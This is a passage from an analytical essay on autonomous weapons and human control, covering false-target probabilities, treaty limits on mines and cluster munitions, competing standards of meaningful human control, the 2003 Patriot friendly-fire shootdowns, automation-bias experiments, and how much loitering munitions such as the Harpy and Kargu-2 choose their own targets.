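The calculation treats every mistake as independent, but a vehicle that one munition mistakes for a target is more likely than average to be mistaken by the next. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of non-target, which a munition has a 5, 10 and 20 per cent chance of attacking. Weighted by how common each kind is, the average is 10 per cent. But if one munition has wrongly reported an object as a target, the chance that a second will do the same is 14.5 per cent, because the object is probably of a kind that is more easily mistaken for a target. Requiring two munitions to report the same object as a target before either strikes would cut the chance of a wrong strike on it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent if their errors were independent. In his example the chance falls only to 1.45 per cent, and it would fall less if fog or unfamiliar ground caused both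 munitions to make the same error.

Random scattering is also unrealistic. Civilian vehicles gather in villages, car parks and queues for fuel, so a search area with a low average density may contain one place where the density is very high. The search order then matters because a single-shot weapon that crosses a village first may strike a civilian vehicle there and never reach the tanks beyond it. Kish and colleagues' general formulas allow the density of false targets to change along the route, but applying them to this case requires knowing where the village is.

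The simple model assumes that nothing moves and that nobody tries to deceive the weapon. Like a success rate from tests, it also leaves out how much harm each mistake would do.

These omissions make the percentages useless as forecasts for any real weapon, but the comparisons are more reliable. More look-alikes and more strikes give any software, however good, more chances to make a mistake, unless something else changes to compensate.

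### Limits in existing law

States have long accepted limits on area and time for weapons that strike without a further human decision. The 1907 convention on sea mines requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, since it might drift into waters its user never meant to mine.

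On land, Amended Protocol II to the CCW, agreed in 1996, lets armies choose whether to control area or time. According to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), users must either place anti-personnel mines in clearly marked and protected minefields or equip them to destroy and deactivate themselves. For the second option, the protocol's technical annex allows at most one mine in ten to fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days.

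In the model, a fence around a minefield brings c close to zero. If no civilians or civilian objects are inside, the chance of hitting one is zero whatever the values of q and A. No other limit makes the weapon's error rate irrelevant to civilians. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, states that control measures can "reduce or at least compensate for" unpredictability. Fencing mostly compensates for it, because the user still doesn't know what will set off a mine or when, but has removed most of the worst possibilities.

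The fence around a minefield has to last as long as the mines remain dangerous. The Mine Ban Treaty, as reproduced by the National Academies, therefore obliges states to mark, monitor and fence their mined areas until they have destroyed every anti-personnel mine inside. Governments found it harder to agree on similar rules for anti-vehicle mines. A 2006 United Nations report listed marked perimeters and the active life of the mines among the most contentious topics in the talks on anti-vehicle mines. That year, 25 states issued their own declaration on these mines, which reaffirmed the fencing approach.

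The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions limits the number of strikes. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions over an area but exempts some sensor-fuzed munitions, whose submunitions look for a target before they strike. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) repeats the conditions in national law:

- The munition contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
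- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single object as its target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two submunitions, well below the limit of nine for exemption from the ban on cluster munitions. The exemption's conditions restrict how many objects one munition can strike and how long an unexploded submunition remains a danger. They do not restrict the size of the search area, what else may be in it, or the size of the warhead, since the weight condition is only a minimum. They also apply to each munition separately. An artillery unit that fired 50 SMArt 155 shells at a district would release 100 submunitions, each of which could strike the wrong object. Even when a weapon is exempt, the lawfulness of a particular attack still depends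 on the general rules.

The ICRC considers these treaties "indicative baselines" for new rules on autonomous weapons. It wants limits on area, duration and the number of strikes, and would allow the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. That last condition would reduce the risk to civilians the most, but it would be hardest to meet in a town, because an army can rarely move everyone out and keep them out. At sea, a crew can often see that no other vessel is near.

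### Are numerical limits arbitrary?

A fixed limit on area would be too loose in some places and too strict in others, because the density of look-alikes varies. The weapon with unlimited strikes and a q of 0.02 has the same 63 per cent chance of hitting a look-alike when it searches 10 square kilometres of town with five look-alikes per square kilometre, 100 square kilometres of farmland with 0.5, or 1,000 square kilometres of desert with 0.05. A treaty that limited every search to 100 square kilometres would permit a search of the town that was almost certain to hit a look-alike, but would forbid a 200-square-kilometre search of the desert, where the risk was 18 per cent.

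Moyes similarly objects to fixed numerical limits on the number and scale of strikes. He thinks clear lines are possible, but only with "metrics that are perhaps inevitably arbitrary", and that the technologies vary too much for one set of figures. He would instead give users a general duty to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes so that a commander can meet the legal obligations for each attack. A commander would also have to understand the weapon's destructive effects.

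A duty to know enough before launching a weapon can apply in both a town and a desert, but outsiders would find it hard to enforce. Two commanders could launch the same weapon over the same district and both sincerely believe that they knew enough. Numerical limits are easier to check. A limit of nine submunitions per munition is arbitrary, since adding a tenth would not make a safe weapon indiscriminate, but an official can count them before buying the weapon, and so can a foreign inspector.

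Numerical limits therefore suit features the manufacturer builds in, such as how many times a weapon can strike or how soon it must destroy itself. A general duty is better for limiting the area a user may search in a particular attack, because the right limit depends too much on what is there for a fixed number to work. States can use both, setting a number as the outer limit and requiring users to stay further inside it when the surroundings make that necessary. Amended Protocol II already takes a similar approach, since mine users must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians even if the mines destroy themselves on time.

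## Human control before launch and during operation

Engineers, commanders and operators can each control part of what a weapon will strike. An engineer writes the target profile years before the weapon is used, a commander can limit the search to one field, and an operator who watches the weapon after activation can cancel a strike. Control can be strong at one of these stages and missing at another. The officer who fires a SMArt 155 can choose the target area carefully but has no control over the shell after firing it. By contrast, a drone operator with a video link may know little about the area at launch but can still call off a strike on a bus.

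In 2018, the CCW expert group divided a weapon's life into phases, from early research through development, purchase and deployment to its use in an attack and a review afterwards. Boulanin and colleagues warn against giving each phase equal weight. An engineer who writes a target profile for tanks can't know that a battalion will launch the weapon beside a hospital, so good design can't replace the judgment of the people who carry out each attack. But those people depend on the design, because a commander can set a time limit only if the weapon has a timer, and an operator can cancel a strike only if the weapon has a radio link.

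### Measures on the weapon, its surroundings and its operator

Boulanin and colleagues sort practical measures for human control into three kinds. Measures on the weapon restrict its target profile, search area, running time and warhead, or add a fail-safe that makes it shut down, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. Measures on the environment keep civilians and civilian objects away, with fences and warnings on land or exclusion zones at sea and in the air. Measures on human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon. Supervision requires a radio link, a usable display and training.

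These measures reduce different unknowns:

| Measure | What will it strike? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower target profile | Fewer kinds of object | No change | No change |
| Limit on running time | Fewer things that arrive by chance | Within the limit | A smaller area, if the weapon moves |
| Limit on search area | Only things inside the area | Little change | Inside the area |
| Keeping civilians out | No civilians, if the barrier holds | No change | No change |
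| Supervision | Nothing that the operator recognises as wrong and stops in time | The operator may find out shortly before | The operator may find out shortly before |

Unlike the other measures, supervision gives people information only after activation. It helps a commander predict the force beforehand only if the commander can rely on the operator to notice a wrong strike and stop it. For example, a commander who expects the weapon to hit only tanks because a sergeant is watching is predicting what the sergeant will do as well as what the weapon will do.

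Boulanin and colleagues held a workshop in 2019 on hypothetical attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and found no combination of control measures that suited them all. For example, if an enemy can jam the radio link, the user needs tighter limits on the weapon itself. They think weapons aimed at people would probably always need supervision or direct remote control, because someone can surrender at any moment. For weapons aimed at objects, they accept that limits on the weapon and its surroundings might sometimes be enough without supervision.

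One proposed general test of human control has two parts. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgment and intent over the use of force in the specific attack. An army might pass the first part with a well-fenced minefield, since it can be fairly sure that the mines will harm no civilians. The second part is harder to pass, because a mine may explode months after a soldier decides to lay it.

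### How much control is enough?

Governments and scholars have proposed several standards for human control. One way to compare them is to apply each to the munition from the previous section, which takes an hour and forty minutes to search 100 square kilometres. Suppose a commander wants to use it against armoured vehicles and nobody can contact it after launch.

Article 36 has argued since 2013 that the law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) credit the organisation with putting control at the centre of the debate. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Roff and Moyes listed what such control needs, including predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, and timely human judgment. The commander would probably fail this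 test without narrowing the search, because nobody could keep track of everything in 100 square kilometres that might match the profile.

The phrase appeals partly because governments with different aims can all accept it, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call "constructive ambiguity". But even its supporters disagree about what it requires. The term "individual attack" is also unclear. If an army may count everything the munition does in an hour and forty minutes as one attack, the commander could claim to have controlled that attack just by approving the launch.

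The Dutch government has treated human control as part of the whole targeting process. In this "wider loop" approach, as Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack, by choosing the targets, the weapon and the area. The munition could meet this standard if the planners had done their work well. The standard reflects how armed forces operate, and it does not require people to be able to recall an autonomous weapon when they cannot recall an artillery shell. But a shell lands within a minute or so, whereas the munition may strike long after the planners last saw the area. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the approach for targets that people have located in advance. They reject it for weapons that search for targets after launch, because the state still owes civilians a duty of care but has given up its means of acting on new information.

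US policy refers to human judgment rather than human control. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its 2023 replacement keeps the phrase. There is good reason to separate the two, because a person can have one without much of the other. An operator steering a drone by a blurred picture has plenty of control but little basis for judgment. A commander may show excellent judgment in choosing when and where to fire a missile that nobody can steer.

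"Appropriate", however, sets no minimum, so American reviewers could approve or reject the search munition without departing from the standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini found the 2012 policy fairly strict in its details. It allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. It allowed unsupervised targeting only for non-lethal force against objects. But senior officials could override these limits. The same weapon could therefore fail its review one year and pass the next because the policy had changed.

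In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test. They consider a system to be under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. If refugees drove into the valley in vehicles that resembled the targets, the commander would have a reason not to strike them, so a munition that met the first condition would hold its fire. A pressure mine fails this condition, even if its mechanism is predictable, because it responds to a farmer's weight the same way it responds to a soldier's.

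This explains well why a predictable weapon can still be out of control. It gives a commander little practical help, though, because nobody can check before launch that a munition will respond correctly to every fact that might matter. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar point about another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that commanders control an outcome if some order they could give would bring it about, and withholding the order would prevent it, in all relevantly similar situations. Commanders would then have to know that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind, and the more cluttered and changeable the battlefield is, the less sure they can be. Software good enough to pass the philosophers' first condition might also need no supervision, which would not satisfy people who want a human decision behind each attack.

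### A standard that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini believe that people must always be able to stop a failing weapon before it harms civilians, must bear criminal responsibility if an attack is unlawful, and must themselves make the moral decision to take a life. They think the amount of control this requires depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, so no single standard fits every weapon.

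They express the requirement as a set of if-then rules, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels. By default, people would have to choose the targets themselves, either unaided (level 1) or from a computer's suggestions (level 2). States could then agree on exceptions:

- If a weapon only defends against objects, such as incoming missiles, it may select and attack them while a person watches with the power to veto (level 4).
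- If people chose the target when planning the attack, an operator need only approve the strike after checking that nothing relevant has changed (level 3).
- If a weapon is aimed at people, or at vehicles or buildings with people inside, level 3 may be enough in a place without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas.
- If a weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm, that counts in favour of returning to levels 1 and 2.

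They rule out level 5, at which nobody can intervene after activation, unless the area and time are so limited that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person. The search munition would therefore be unlawful. They would also make no exception for the British Brimstone missile when it searches for targets inside a box its operator has drawn on a map, although they call this a borderline case. They note that an earlier Brimstone, which worked only in this way, did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser.

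The model is much more specific than the alternatives, and it explains why a ship-defence gun and a drone over a town might need different treatment. But the exceptions depend on international agreement. If states had to agree unanimously, as they do in the CCW, one government could block an exception for a gun that endangers no civilians. A government could also escape the rules altogether by refusing to join the treaty. The levels also do not specify limits on area or time. The SMArt 155 operates at level 5, so whether it is allowed depends entirely on whether an area of a few hectares and a period of a few seconds are limited enough.

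Boulanin and colleagues raise another problem with sorting weapons by level. If a person approves whatever the computer proposes, weapons at levels 2 and 3 could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise this danger and would require training and displays that explain the computer's suggestions. At levels 3 and 4, their model still depends on a person who can tell a good strike from a bad one and act in time.

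### Awareness, time and a working link

An operator can stop a wrong strike only after realising that it is wrong, which requires information about the target and its surroundings. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish seeing a target directly or by video from seeing a symbol on a radar screen. The symbol shows that something matched the target profile, but the operator needs another source of information to discover that the match was a mistake.

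The operator also needs time. Suppose a munition shows its operator a match 12 seconds before it will strike. If the picture takes one second to arrive and a command to cancel takes one second to return, the operator has ten seconds to assess the match and act. If three munitions find matches at once, the operator has only about three seconds for each. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the delay between a person's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. With a delay of minutes, this operator could not cancel the strike in time.

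An enemy will try to jam the link between the weapon and its operator, so designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it keeps attacking, the enemy can remove human supervision by jamming, perhaps while the weapon is over a town. If it stops, the enemy can protect its tanks with a jammer. An armed force will be tempted to let the weapon keep attacking in the fighting where it most expects jamming. Approval of a weapon that keeps attacking after losing contact should therefore not depend on supervision.

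Even with a good link, people are poor at monitoring machines that seldom need intervention. Boulanin and colleagues describe three ways supervision fails. Operators may trust the system too much and stop checking it, or trust it too little and override it when it is right. They may also lose track of what is happening and be unable to catch up in an emergency. Pilots have had this last problem when an autopilot suddenly disconnected, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

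More staff can help, but only to a limited extent. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. A drone with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of 20 such drones would need 41. Armed forces that buy swarms so that a few people can operate many drones are unlikely to accept that ratio. If one person supervises all 20, the formula gives little reason to expect that person to catch a mistake.

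### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen then indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado.

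The inquiry found failures at every stage of control. The designers had based the computer's profile on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so it was very broad, and the Tornado matched it when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the profile should have been much narrower, based on the known Iraqi threat. The profile also took account of whether an aircraft answered a radio challenge called identification friend or foe. The Tornado's equipment for answering had a fault, probably a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. An encrypted reply would have prevented the attack. The battery did not have the codes to send a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

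The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

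US Central Command also found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news story. The case is important for human control because the crew had followed their rules and training, so the remedy could not simply be to find operators who would do so.

In early April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. A December 2004 Washington Post report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, said military investigators attributed his death partly to operators at two Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both cases and indicated that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

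The board considered the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The coalition also flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles, and the two shootdowns amount to about one error per 20,000 sorties. But if the batteries fired only at the nine missiles and the two aircraft, nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. That share would be a strong reason for a crew to check an alarm, which they might see no reason to doubt if they knew only the error rate per sortie.

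According to the board, the operating procedure was "largely automatic", and crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control. It also found that data passed poorly between air-defence systems and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Giving operators more authority would have achieved little unless they also had better information.

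Sharkey places the Patriot at level 4, but the British inquiry's account of the Tornado shootdown fits level 3 better, since the Patriot's crew decided to fire. By the definition used here, the Patriot was not an autonomous weapon in that case. The distinction made little practical difference, because almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the computer whose conclusion they were supposed to judge.

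Some researchers put less emphasis on the operators. Ding (2024) argues that the software choices of procurement officials and contractors were central to the Patriot incidents, though he accepts that human error played a part. The British findings about the profile support him, because a narrower profile might have saved the Tornado even if the battery's crew had made decisions no faster.

Crews can also trust a system too little. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as an example, in which the crew disregarded correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. Ding includes the incident among his cases of software choices that added to the risk. Both explanations can be true, since a confusing display can lead people to disregard accurate data.

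These problems have outlasted the technology of 2003. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at an American F/A-18 after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on a Navy investigation that described a series of problems before the shootdown. Like the Tornado, the F/A-18 was a friendly aircraft returning through an area where the crew expected missiles.

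### Experiments with wrong advice

Accidents show that trusting a machine too much can kill people, but they do not show how common such over-trust is. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Cummings's Tomahawk experiment found this bias in people supervising missiles, and newer studies have tested many more participants on a simpler task.

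Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

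Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects that overconfidence.

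However, switching answers was not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing between two answers would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by following advice. The study shows who is more easily swayed by an AI, but its switching rates don't measure how often an AI would mislead a competent operator.

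Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to answering that. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

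The cadets got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. They think military education and training with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

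The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy. An operator who defers to well-tested software may still trust it too much on unfamiliar ground, where Shaya's vehicle-recognition network did badly.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is a bigger problem than over-trust, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then have counted as rejecting its advice. The researchers counted 1,592 trials, which is close to the expected total of all trials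 with AI advice, about 1,560, given 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine.

Neither experiment tested the main task of a person supervising an autonomous weapon, which is to interrupt a strike that will otherwise go ahead. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. A Patriot commander described the real job to John Hawley, a US Army researcher, as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, noting that their design could not detect failures to act when a system gives no warning.

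Better software may make a weapon harder to supervise. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of over-trust with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce the number of wrong strikes. If a weapon picks the wrong target ten times in 100 and its operator catches eight of those mistakes, two wrong strikes remain. If a better weapon picks the wrong target once in 100 and its operator catches only three mistakes in ten, an average of 0.7 remain. Civilians are safer in the second case, but the operator contributes very little to that safety.

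*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) concludes that training and design can make operators more alert, based on cases involving Tesla cars, airliners and military air defence. Hawley, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, says that an operator without proper training is just "a warm body at the system's control station". He wants operators to learn where a system fails, practise unusual cases, and keep practising because unused skills fade.

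### When a veto makes a difference

An armed force could measure how much its supervisors contribute by adding false targets to exercises and counting how many strikes on them the supervisors stop. In the earlier calculation, a weapon with unlimited strikes that misidentified one look-alike in 50 had a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one look-alike in 100 square kilometres. If the operator stopped nine wrong strikes in ten, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. If the operator stopped one in ten, it would still be 59 per cent. There is a human on the loop in both cases, but only the first operator gives the commander much more control over what the weapon strikes.

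Operators are most likely to catch the software's mistakes when they can see something it did not take into account. A person watching live video from one slow drone, with no other tasks, may recognise a school bus that the software has labelled a troop carrier. The Patriot crew could have had the same advantage with a working connection to people who knew where the Tornado was. An operator who sees only the software's label, or has only three seconds to decide, will mostly repeat the software's mistakes.

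The operator must also be free to veto an attack. If the rules tell crews to fire when the system reports a threat, or if commanders punish missing a missile more severely than firing by mistake, operators may rarely use the veto the software gives them. The Patriot crews had learned to fire early, so waiting looked like a failure, even though it would probably have saved the Tornado.

Some defensive weapons have to react faster than anyone can check each target, so a human supervisor may be able to prevent a second mistaken shot but not the first. People have to control the first shot beforehand, by narrowing the target profile, keeping other traffic away and activating the weapon only when an attack is likely. A commander deciding whether to use such a weapon should assume that nobody will be able to stop the first shot.

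## Whether more autonomy means less control and less predictability

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that the more autonomy a weapon has, the less people can predict or control what it does. The argument has three steps:

1. People who let a weapon choose its target exchange knowledge of a specific target for a general description.
2. The less they know about the target, the less predictable the force becomes.
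3. The less predictable the force is, the less control people have over it.

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, make a detailed case for this view. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving on a target, and studied the use of such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They conclude that putting sensor-based targeting on munitions that fly further and for longer appears to have made it harder to foresee "where, when, and against whom force is used". They argue that this may make human control "more nominal than meaningful".

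The United States has argued almost the reverse in the CCW expert group, saying that automated functions can bring a weapon's effects closer to what the commander intended. Which view is right depends partly on which functions people automate, and these differ a good deal among existing weapons.

### Six weapons compared

Most of the weapons in this table have come up already. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with target-recognition software, made by the Israeli company Rafael. The searching swarm is a type of design, not a particular product.

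| Weapon | What the machine decides | What people fix beforehand | Can people intervene? | What, when and where the user can expect it to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Whether the load is heavy enough | The place, the threshold and sometimes a self-destruction time | Usually not | Any heavy vehicle, at any time while the mine works, at a known spot |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun, automatic mode | Which approaching object to fire at, and when | When the gun is on and what counts as a threat | Yes, but perhaps not before the first burst | Almost certainly a missile, during the attack, close to the ship |
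| Harpy radar-hunting munition | Which transmitting radar to dive on | The search area and a library of radar signals | Only if the version has a data link | A radar with a matching signal, at any time in a search that may last hours, anywhere in the area |
| SPICE-250 bomb, normal use | Where the assigned target is in the camera picture | The type of target and the target for each bomb | Yes, as an option, according to Rafael | The assigned target, at the end of the bomb's flight, near its expected position |
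| Drone finishing an attack | How to keep following the chosen object | The object | Until the radio link fails | The chosen object unless the software loses it, within seconds, near where the operator last saw it |
| Searching swarm | Which objects match and which drone attacks each one | The area, the target profile and the number of drones | Perhaps by recalling the swarm, but hardly by checking each strike | Anything that matches, at any time in the search, perhaps in several places at once |

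The Phalanx entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Its radar detects an approaching object, and its computer assesses whether the object is a threat. The system then tracks the object, fires at it, and checks whether it was destroyed. According to Sari, the operator does not have to do anything during this sequence.

Accounts of the Harpy depend more on its Israeli manufacturer, IAI. The crew programs it to fly to an area and circle until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library. It then dives on the radar. If the radar stops transmitting before the Harpy hits it, the Harpy goes back to circling. It has no camera, so it cannot detect a school beside the radar.

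How long the Harpy can search is uncertain. IAI advertises nine hours in the air, while an account that Sari quotes gives two and a half hours of searching, perhaps for a different version. Bode and Watts could not verify whether armed forces have used the Harpy autonomously. IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s that lets an operator designate the target, so operators may have controlled some Harpys more closely than the usual description suggests.

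Rafael said in 2019 that, before a strike, the SPICE-250's software learns what a type of target looks like. As the bomb approaches, the software compares the camera picture with what it has learned. Rafael said the pilot normally assigns a particular target to each bomb, so the software only has to find something a person has already chosen. If the bomb cannot find that target, its next action depends on the user's policy and rules of engagement. Rafael said it might later add automatic selection of a second target.

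Sari goes further and considers a hypothetical weapon, based on the SPICE-250, that searches an area for several types of target, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them. He assumes this for the sake of analysis and does not claim to describe how any air force uses the bomb.

Manufacturers add to the confusion when they use "autonomous" to describe drones that finish an attack on a target a person has picked. The Polish company WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous" attack mode for its Warmate munition, but the mode works on a target that someone has selected. The Israeli company Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" while saying that it strikes "operator-designated targets".

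Drones advertised as a swarm may not choose anything themselves. Bode and Watts cite an earlier finding that many advertised swarms are remotely controlled or follow a preprogrammed plan. STM, a Turkish company, has advertised its Kargu-2 drones as able to operate in groups of up to 20, but a group of that size could be flown in either of those ways. In a searching swarm, the drones would share what they detected and divide the targets among themselves, either through a central computer or by exchanging signals directly.

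### How much choice drones have in Ukraine

A drone often loses its radio link shortly before it strikes, because the enemy is jamming the signal or the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. Armies therefore have good reason to want drones that can finish an attack without an operator. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian loitering munitions "release force without human approval in the terminal stage of operation".

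That could describe two different attacks. In one, an operator marks an armoured vehicle 600 metres ahead and then loses the video feed. The drone, flying at 20 metres a second, follows the marked vehicle for another 30 seconds and hits it. In the other, the link fails before the operator has marked anything, and the drone attacks the first vehicle its software recognises as a target.

Nobody approves the last moment of either attack, but only the second drone chooses its target. With the first, nobody can call off the strike during those 30 seconds, even if the crew climbs out to surrender or a bus pulls up alongside. That is a real loss of control, even though the operator chose the vehicle and knew roughly when and where the drone would hit it.

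The reports, as Bode summarises them, indicate that Ukrainian forces have let software control the final approach in some attacks. They do not establish how often, if ever, those forces have also let software choose the target. Drone software has changed quickly during the war, so the reports are weak evidence about practice at the end of 2026.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone that weighs about seven kilograms and can fly for 30 minutes. It became famous because of one paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. Many news reports treated the paragraph as evidence of the first autonomous attack on people.

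The panel wrote that in 2020 forces allied to the Libyan government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters with armed drones "or" with lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The panel did not specify which kind of weapon carried out any particular strike, and it described how the Kargu-2 was programmed but no attack the weapon made. Hitoshi Nasu pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

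Even with a drone that can attack without a data link, an operator could have chosen the target by marking a lorry before the link ended or entering the coordinates of a parked vehicle. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone could also search for a target itself, but an army could still fly such a drone by hand.

STM's statements changed after the panel's report attracted attention. In 2018, the company advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", though its promotional video also described the drone attacking after "entry of the target coordinates", which a person would have to supply. In June 2021, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The next month, the company said it limited the drone's autonomy to navigation.

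Bode and Watts think STM probably changed how it described the drone, not the drone itself. This is plausible, but it does not show which description was accurate. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the report and a reason to play it down afterwards.

Witnesses could not have told whether the drone was operating autonomously because, as UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* puts it, "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one." To find out, investigators would need the drone's settings and flight records, or reliable testimony from its operators. Without them, the case is poor evidence that autonomy made the force in Libya less predictable, because nobody has established that the drone chose a target.

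### Not choosing a target and not knowing it

Every autonomous weapon reduces the user's control over the choice of target, since by definition the user does not pick the individual target. But if "more autonomy" just means more automation, it does not necessarily mean less control. All 24 munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue appear to have some automated navigation, yet manufacturers advertise most of them as needing a person to approve the target.

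People who let a weapon choose its target may still know what it will hit. Suppose scouts have searched a valley and found one enemy radar and nothing else that transmits a similar signal. A crew that sends a Harpy there can predict its target about as well as a crew that aims a missile at the radar. Sari points out that selecting something presupposes alternatives, and the Harpy has only one possible target in this valley.

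People can also choose a target without knowing what it is. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fired on the basis of a screen symbol that misidentified the aircraft. How much knowledge people lose by letting a weapon choose the target depends on what they would have known if they had chosen it themselves, and on how many different things the weapon might strike.

### When a general description is enough

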